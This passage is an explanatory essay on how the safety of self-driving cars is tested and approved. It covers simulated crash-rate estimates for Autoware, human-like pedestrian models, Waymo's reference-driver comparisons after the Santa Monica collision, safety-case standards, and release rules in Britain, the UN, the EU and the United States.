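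*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a test for outsiders who cannot inspect a car's software. At each moment, a program takes every manoeuvre that each nearby driver might make and multiplies its probability by the probability that it would cause a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle, then makes the dangerous manoeuvres of the vehicle with the highest total more likely, while the others drive normally. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at each step. If a driver would normally cut in with a probability of 0.001 and the program raises this to 0.5, that step multiplies the weight by 0.002.

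Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. After about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan.

The search also found specific faults. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a particular position as it entered. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle approaching a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. A human driver would have expected that vehicle to stop. The Autoware manual already mentioned this limitation, so the fault came from the design rather than a hidden cue.

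The test could not have shown whether Autoware relied on an unusual visual cue, because Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave it the exact positions of other road users. The result would have been the same even if Autoware's cameras could detect pedestrians only when they wore plain coats.

### Where a directed search does not look

The program uses a model of a human driver, in place of the car under test, to estimate which manoeuvres would cause a crash. This directs the search towards scenes that are dangerous for people, but a car that relies on an unusual cue may fail in scenes that people find easy.

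In the cut-in example, suppose that the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters because of a cue nobody knows about. Its true crash rate is then 15 per million. The test includes only about 9,000 ordinary encounters, so about nine times out of ten it produces no such crash, and the estimate stays near 5 per million. Otherwise, a single such crash raises the estimate to more than 100 per million. The method is correct on average over many runs, but a developer who runs it once will probably miss the larger of the two problems. If *q* never includes a kind of scene, no number of runs will reveal failures in it.

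Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 basic skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and it passed six. For the cut-in test, they used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find realistic distances and speeds, then chose 36 cases, with more of them in the dangerous range. They assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. This assumption can fail. PlanT 2.0, for example, stopped waiting for oncoming traffic when the car was turned slightly.

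The skill tests measure excessive caution, which a crash count leaves out. Autoware never hit a vehicle that cut in, but it reacted too cautiously in 81 per cent of these tests, which could surprise a driver behind it.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of possible scenes is dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each scene occurs. Testers then don't need large collections of recorded traffic to estimate those frequencies, *p*(*x*). But the measure weights a scene that almost never happens the same as one that happens daily, so it cannot replace a crash rate.

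### Simulated pedestrians and drivers

A simulated scene is a poor test of interaction if the people in it don't respond as real people would. Suppose a developer wants to know whether new software would still stop for a family at the kerb and then set off as they step out, as the car in the 2023 video did. If the simulator replays the family's recorded movements, they will step out at the same moment whatever the car does. If it uses pedestrians who always wait for the car to leave, they will never step out in front of it. In either case, the car's hesitation can't mislead the family into stepping out.

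Simulated drivers can also be too careful. Liu and colleagues give each of theirs a small probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. This leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and other errors without a script. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to bring the mix of crashes closer to real data. Their simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The adjustment partly explains this agreement, so it is weak evidence that the drivers behave realistically before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses the same problem by using records of real crashes to guide how simulated road users move.

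Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, built a simulated pedestrian with human limits for the CARLA simulator. It receives information about only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and estimates their distance with some error. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and any change of movement begins after an average delay of 0.35 seconds.

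The pedestrian learned to cross by reinforcement learning. It received 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 if a vehicle hit it. It also lost points for the time it took, for running or stepping back, and for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. The researchers did not program it to hesitate or turn back, but both can be sensible for someone who wants to cross quickly and cannot judge the traffic exactly.

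Wang and colleagues checked how human the result was by comparing it with ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians. For example, people hesitate more in dense traffic, accept smaller gaps after a long wait, and start crossing earlier if a car stops farther away. The researchers ran 6,000 simulated crossings in moving traffic and controlled tests in which they varied one factor at a time.

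The model's behaviour generally changed in the same direction as people's. With each step from low to medium to high traffic density, its odds of turning back after starting to cross rose by a factor of 2.8. The evidence for running was much weaker, as the odds rose by a factor of only 1.1 (interval 1.0 to 1.2). Vehicles hit the model in 7.5 per cent of crossings and CARLA's standard pedestrian in 23.3 per cent. Both rates are far higher than on real roads.

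The comparison shows that the model's reactions go in the right direction, but it does not establish that they are the right size. The model's crossing times differed from those of the people in the earlier experiments, and the researchers chose the rewards themselves. The model covers only single pedestrians at marked crossings and does not include traffic lights. It could not yet recreate the incident with the family, who were in a group, waved at the car and had no marked crossing. But its simulated pedestrian can step out and then retreat, which may already reveal how a car responds to someone who changes her mind.

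### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A car can also check whether a scene resembles its training data. One method compares the network's internal description of the scene with its descriptions of training scenes, and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are very different. Another trains several networks separately and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. During development, engineers can use these alarms to choose scenes for further training and testing. On the road, an alarm could make the car slow down or request help from a remote worker.

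Dangerous unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every million scenes are unfamiliar in a way that would make the car fail. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other scenes would give 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the car braked at every alarm, about 99 per cent of the braking would be unnecessary and could endanger the driver behind. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. A stricter alarm threshold could achieve this, but the detector would miss more of the dangerous scenes.

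Unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. A bus with a new advertisement may be unfamiliar but harmless, while a wall with a photograph of a road on it is dangerous and may look familiar. Separate networks don't necessarily solve this problem, because networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

Even a correct alarm helps only if the car then responds safely. The policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested had no safe fallback, and stopping is not always a good option.

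### Running silently alongside a human driver

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the new software receives the sensor data and plans what it would do, without controlling the car. The software stores the moments when its plan differs from the person's driving by more than a set amount, and engineers review them. This tests the software on real streets without letting it endanger anyone, and engineers do not have to think of the difficult scenes in advance.

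Most disagreements are harmless, because even two good drivers would change lanes or start braking at different times. If the software and the driver disagree once every 50 miles, and the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, engineers have to review about 2,000 disagreements to find one such mistake. They can shorten the list by ignoring small differences, but they may then miss a car that brakes half a second late for a child.

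The software's plan can also match the driver's actions for the wrong reason. If the software has missed a pedestrian, it may still plan to brake once the driver's braking has slowed the car. Engineers have to check what it planned before the driver reacted.

Silent running is also an open-loop test, so nobody finds out whether other road users would have understood the software's driving.

### Cues that stay the same in every test

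Some training methods are meant to exclude misleading cues by finding patterns that stay reliable across environments. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that these methods fail if a misleading cue is the same in every environment observed. Testing has the same limit. An invariance test changes only what someone thought to list, and a search in simulation can vary only what the simulator can render. Silent running includes whatever is on the real road, but a cue that works on all the roads used for testing will not cause a disagreement.

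All of these methods could miss software's reliance on the shimmer that a camera produces around a bicycle's spokes under street lamps. Testers would not list the shimmer, because people cannot see it. A simulator would leave it out unless its programmers had reproduced how that camera responds to those lamps. If every test city has the same lamps, the software will plan to slow for the woman with the bicycle whenever the human driver does. The fault may appear only when the operator expands to a city with different lamps.

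## Human yardsticks, safety cases and the rules for release

No set of tests can rule out every unknown cue, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a car to drive without a human driver. Developers often compare the car with a model of a good driver, then write a safety case that gives their reasons for releasing it. In some countries, a public authority has to accept those reasons before the car is released.

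### A model of an attentive driver

A reference driver is a model of how an attentive, competent person would respond to a danger. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modelled driver is sober and never looks away from the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. NIEON is therefore a stricter standard for emergency responses than the average human driver.

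The modelled driver's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops. As Waymo (2022) explains, a driver reacts quickly if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if the danger builds up gradually. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe the method. For each conflict, Waymo's researchers mark the moment *T*₁ when another road user starts to do something surprising and the moment *T*₂ when the surprise is complete. The model then gives

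response time = *a* + *b*(*T*₂ − *T*₁).

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. After the response time, the modelled driver's braking builds to 8.3 m/s² over about 0.28 seconds. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and use the best of the three outcomes. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) that a real driver must choose a direction without knowing the outcome, which makes the model better than a person.

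Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software and found 16 conflicts in which it had to brake or steer urgently. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and the modelled human prevented 10. The risk of serious injury fell by 93 per cent with the software and 84 per cent with the modelled human. The software's lead of two collisions is small, and the result suggests that attention alone would have prevented most of these crashes.

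### The estimate for Santa Monica

After one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, Waymo used its model to estimate how a person would have driven. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), whereas the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The Robot Report notes that outsiders can hardly verify the estimate because Waymo has not released a video.

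The published braking figures do show how small a delay could account for the difference. If the car and the modelled human brake equally hard, the human starts braking later by

(*u*ₕ² − *u*꜀²) / 2*av*.

Here *v* is the shared approach speed (7.6 m/s), *a* is the braking rate (8.3 m/s²), and *u*ₕ and *u*꜀ are the human's and the car's speeds at impact (6.3 and 2.7 m/s). The result is about a quarter of a second. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person, so this limited estimate is believable.

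But the model takes over only once the conflict has begun. Until then, it copies whatever the car did, so the modelled human also approached at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to measure the emergency response separately from the driving that led up to it. If the car had approached at 25 mph, the modelled human would have done the same, and the car might still have performed better.

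Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful driver would have become more cautious before the child was visible. A child stepping out between double-parked cars is ordinary during school drop-off. He also tells Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

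A lower approach speed would have helped even a driver with human reflexes. At 17 mph, the modelled human starts braking only about 2.1 metres before reaching the girl. If she had appeared when the car was in the same place but travelling at 10 mph, the same braking would have stopped it in about 1.8 metres.

Waymo's defenders reply that real drivers are often worse than this careful driver. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, the parent and street-safety advocate Leonora Camner calls distracted and speeding drivers the most persistent threat to children and welcomes the robotaxis' consistent speeds. The car was also travelling well below the 25 mph limit. These are good reasons to think it drove better than many people would have, but they don't show that it drove as carefully as it should have. For this reason, Changing Lanes'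 *Better Than Whom?* treats Koopman's careful and competent driver as a stronger standard than the always-attentive driver.

Waymo has since introduced a reference driver, ReD, that could address the objection more directly. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low. The model simulates several ways the next few seconds could go and compares them with the driver's goals, such as making progress and keeping a safe margin. If events keep departing from the plan, surprise accumulates until the model makes a new plan.

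Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested the underlying model in three conflicts between cars: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car fails to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in the first two, then applied it unchanged to the third. This is a fair test of whether the model works for a new conflict, but none of the three involved a pedestrian or a child hidden behind a parked car. The tests therefore do not show how fast a careful person would have driven past the school.

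### Errors that the comparison can miss

Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it in simulated conflicts that other road users start, for example by running a red light. According to Kusano and colleagues, the company groups these by the type of conflict and the kind of road user involved. In each group, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury. It must also meet both criteria across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo compares the car with a faster human response, because the injuries can be worse.

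The groups prevent a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists, but strange errors can still go unnoticed within a group. Suppose a group contains 200 cases in which a pedestrian steps into the road. NIEON hits the pedestrian in 20 cases, and the self-driving car does so in 12. The self-driving car passes, even if three of its 12 collisions are with people who had been in plain view for several seconds.

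The test contains few easy cases, since Kusano and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that distinguish a slower human response from a faster one. They argue that adding many easy cases would not affect the result because the car and the modelled human would have the same outcome. This assumption may be false for a car that relies on an unusual cue. They acknowledge that a car can fail in situations the modelled human would easily avoid, but they leave those failures to other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated driving.

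They also don't test every variation in details such as vehicle colour, because there would be too many combinations. A car that misses pedestrians in a certain coat could therefore pass. This test would not have included the utility pole in Phoenix, since a pole cannot start a conflict.

The test also leaves out later collisions. If the car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian and an uninvolved driver then hits it from behind, that crash doesn't count, because Waymo's researchers would have to predict the other driver's reaction to include it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether the car's emergency braking endangers people behind it.

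### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, for example that the car can carry passengers at night in one city without unreasonable risk. It then divides this into narrower claims, for example that the car detects people crossing away from a crosswalk, and supports each with test results, analysis or experience on the road. Reviewers look for claims without enough evidence and assumptions nobody has checked.

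The evidence for a claim in a safety case may hold only under the conditions tested. If a car relies on the shimmer around bicycle spokes to detect bicycles, even 9,990 detections out of 10,000 don't show that it can detect them under other street lamps. The safety case would need a separate claim about performance under different lamps, and reviewers may not notice if that claim is missing.

Three standards guide this work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The pole collision fits this description, since Waymo's sensors and computers were apparently working as designed. UL 4600, whose development Koopman led, covers the safety case as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

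| Standard | What developers do about learned components | What they do about unknown situations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Treat a model's weaknesses as possible design inadequacies | Search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | Justify the training data and consider how the model could fail unexpectedly | Measure on the road whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold |
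| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and gather evidence that it meets them | Look for conditions that the data do not cover, and monitor the model in use |

Of the three standards, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses generalisation most directly, because developers have to consider how well their data represent the conditions of use. But data can represent a city's streets accurately and still contain a shortcut, as the recordings of a car waiting at a red light did. None of the standards prescribes a test for such shortcuts or a maximum error rate for every car. The standards' value depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for problems and how independent the reviewers are.

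Kusano and colleagues connect their collision tests to ISO 21448 as a way to cover more known hazardous situations. When test driving produces a conflict that isn't in their library, they add it. This makes an unknown situation known, but only after a car has encountered it and someone has recognised what was new about it.

### Safeguards against a cue nobody found

Engineers can also try to limit the harm from cues that testing missed. Aurora sets fixed limits on its trucks, which it calls invariants because they must hold throughout the drive. According to Bagnell, the system proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive, and it does not avoid one expected collision by causing another.

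An invariant's usefulness depends on how accurately the system represents the road. Bagnell notes that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway. If the system mistakes a closed lane between cones for an open one, the truck can comply with the rule and still drive into the construction zone. Engineers also have to think of each limit in advance.

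An independent collision check is simpler. It is a separate program that compares the planned path with the positions of nearby objects and brakes if they overlap. In Kenny and colleagues' trial, separate rules stopped the car for a cyclist the learned planner had not accounted for. But the check has to ignore harmless objects such as blowing paper bags, and it could mistakenly ignore a pole. If it is too sensitive, the car brakes unnecessarily, which was Uber's reason for delaying its automatic braking in Tempe.

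A check on the planner helps less if it fails in the same cases as the planner. Suppose the planner misses one hazard in 1,000 and the check misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss one hazard in 100,000. But if a tenth of the planner's misses come from a perception fault that makes the check miss the hazard too, both miss about 11 in 100,000, which is about 11 times as many.

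Using different types of sensors reduces this risk because they fail under different conditions, but only if the software does not let a sensor that is wrong override the others. Training can undermine this safeguard, because a network that can predict the human driver's braking from the camera alone may not learn to use the lidar.

Remote help depends on the car detecting that it needs help. A car that misjudges a pole with high confidence doesn't send a request. Even when it does, the remote worker can be wrong, as in the school bus incident of January 2026, or too slow to respond to a danger two seconds away. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica collision, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Help of this kind is useful after a collision, but it could not have prevented this one.

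### What the law requires before release

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise self-driving vehicles and requires it to publish safety principles intended to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the Act's effect depends on more detailed regulations. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing a risk in time and "competent" as driving well in a critical situation. On that reading, NIEON measures competence, and Koopman's objection is about care.

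A legal standard of careful and competent driving is broad enough to cover errors that no human would make, but it is hard to turn into a test. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests focus too much on avoiding collisions and don't match what regulators need for authorisation and monitoring. They propose criteria for judging both single scenes and a car's overall behaviour, before and after release.

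United Nations Regulation 157 makes the human standard more precise, but only for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation contains two driver models that distinguish preventable from unpreventable collisions in three kinds of conflict. The first simulates a driver who notices a vehicle cutting in once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to respond. This driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second simulates a driver who brakes gently at an early sign of risk and harder as the danger grows.

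Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared these models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

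All 38 events were near-crashes, so the human drivers had avoided a collision in every one, and the first model might have done better in a comparison with crashes. But an approval authority that relied on that model could excuse a car for a collision that ordinary drivers had avoided. Neither model can steer, and Olleja and colleagues conclude that both need substantial improvement before they are suitable for regulation.

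The UN has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and tests on tracks and roads. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are similar. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic situations and hazards, and whether its simulations are valid. The manufacturer must also report data from cars in use.

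The United States has no federal approval step for driving software, although some states, including California, require permits. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and protection in crashes. NHTSA then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. After the school bus incidents in Austin, Topka had to ask Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall.

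Koopman suggests federal tests of how cars behave around school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. The tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators a firmer basis for recalls, though passing would not prove that a car was safe. Developers can learn to prepare for a fixed test, as the simulator benchmarks have shown, so regulators would need to vary the scenes.

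| Legal system | Main evidence before release | Is evidence about generalisation a separate condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles | No, but the human standard is broad enough to include it |
| UN Regulation 157 | Tests and audits, with driver models for three motorway conflicts | No |
| European Union | Safety concept, traffic situations and validated simulations | No, though a wide range of situations provides indirect evidence |
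| United States, federal | The manufacturer's own certification | No |

None of these systems requires developers to show which cues a car uses. An authority could ask for something more practical, such as results from a city left out of training, or from paired tests in which only an irrelevant detail changes. An assessor might request such evidence as part of the safety concept under the European rules, while American federal law lets the company decide whether to gather it before release.

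### Releasing a car in stages

Developers can limit the consequences of a mistaken decision to release by starting with a few cars, a small area and easy conditions. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo may start this way and expand within months as evidence accumulates. Before moving to a new city, Waymo's engineers look for features that could affect the car, such as steep hills or a low sun, and add tests for them.

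A small release exposes fewer people to a fault but takes longer to reveal it. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, an error that occurs once every million miles would appear about four times a week. If only 5 per cent of the cars had the new software, the same error would appear about once every five weeks. A company that waits only two weeks before updating the other cars will probably miss it.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the car after release to check whether it still meets the standards the company used to approve it. The company has to look for more than crashes, and Koopman asks how it would learn of a traffic violation before somebody posts a video of it.

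Koopman also asks what evidence should make a company suspend its service while it repairs a fault. Waymo refused to suspend service during school bus hours in Austin, but it could have put safety drivers in its cars or avoided the buses' known positions. He proposes that states give automated drivers penalty points, as they do human drivers, and suspend operations or restrict where the cars may drive after repeated dangerous violations.
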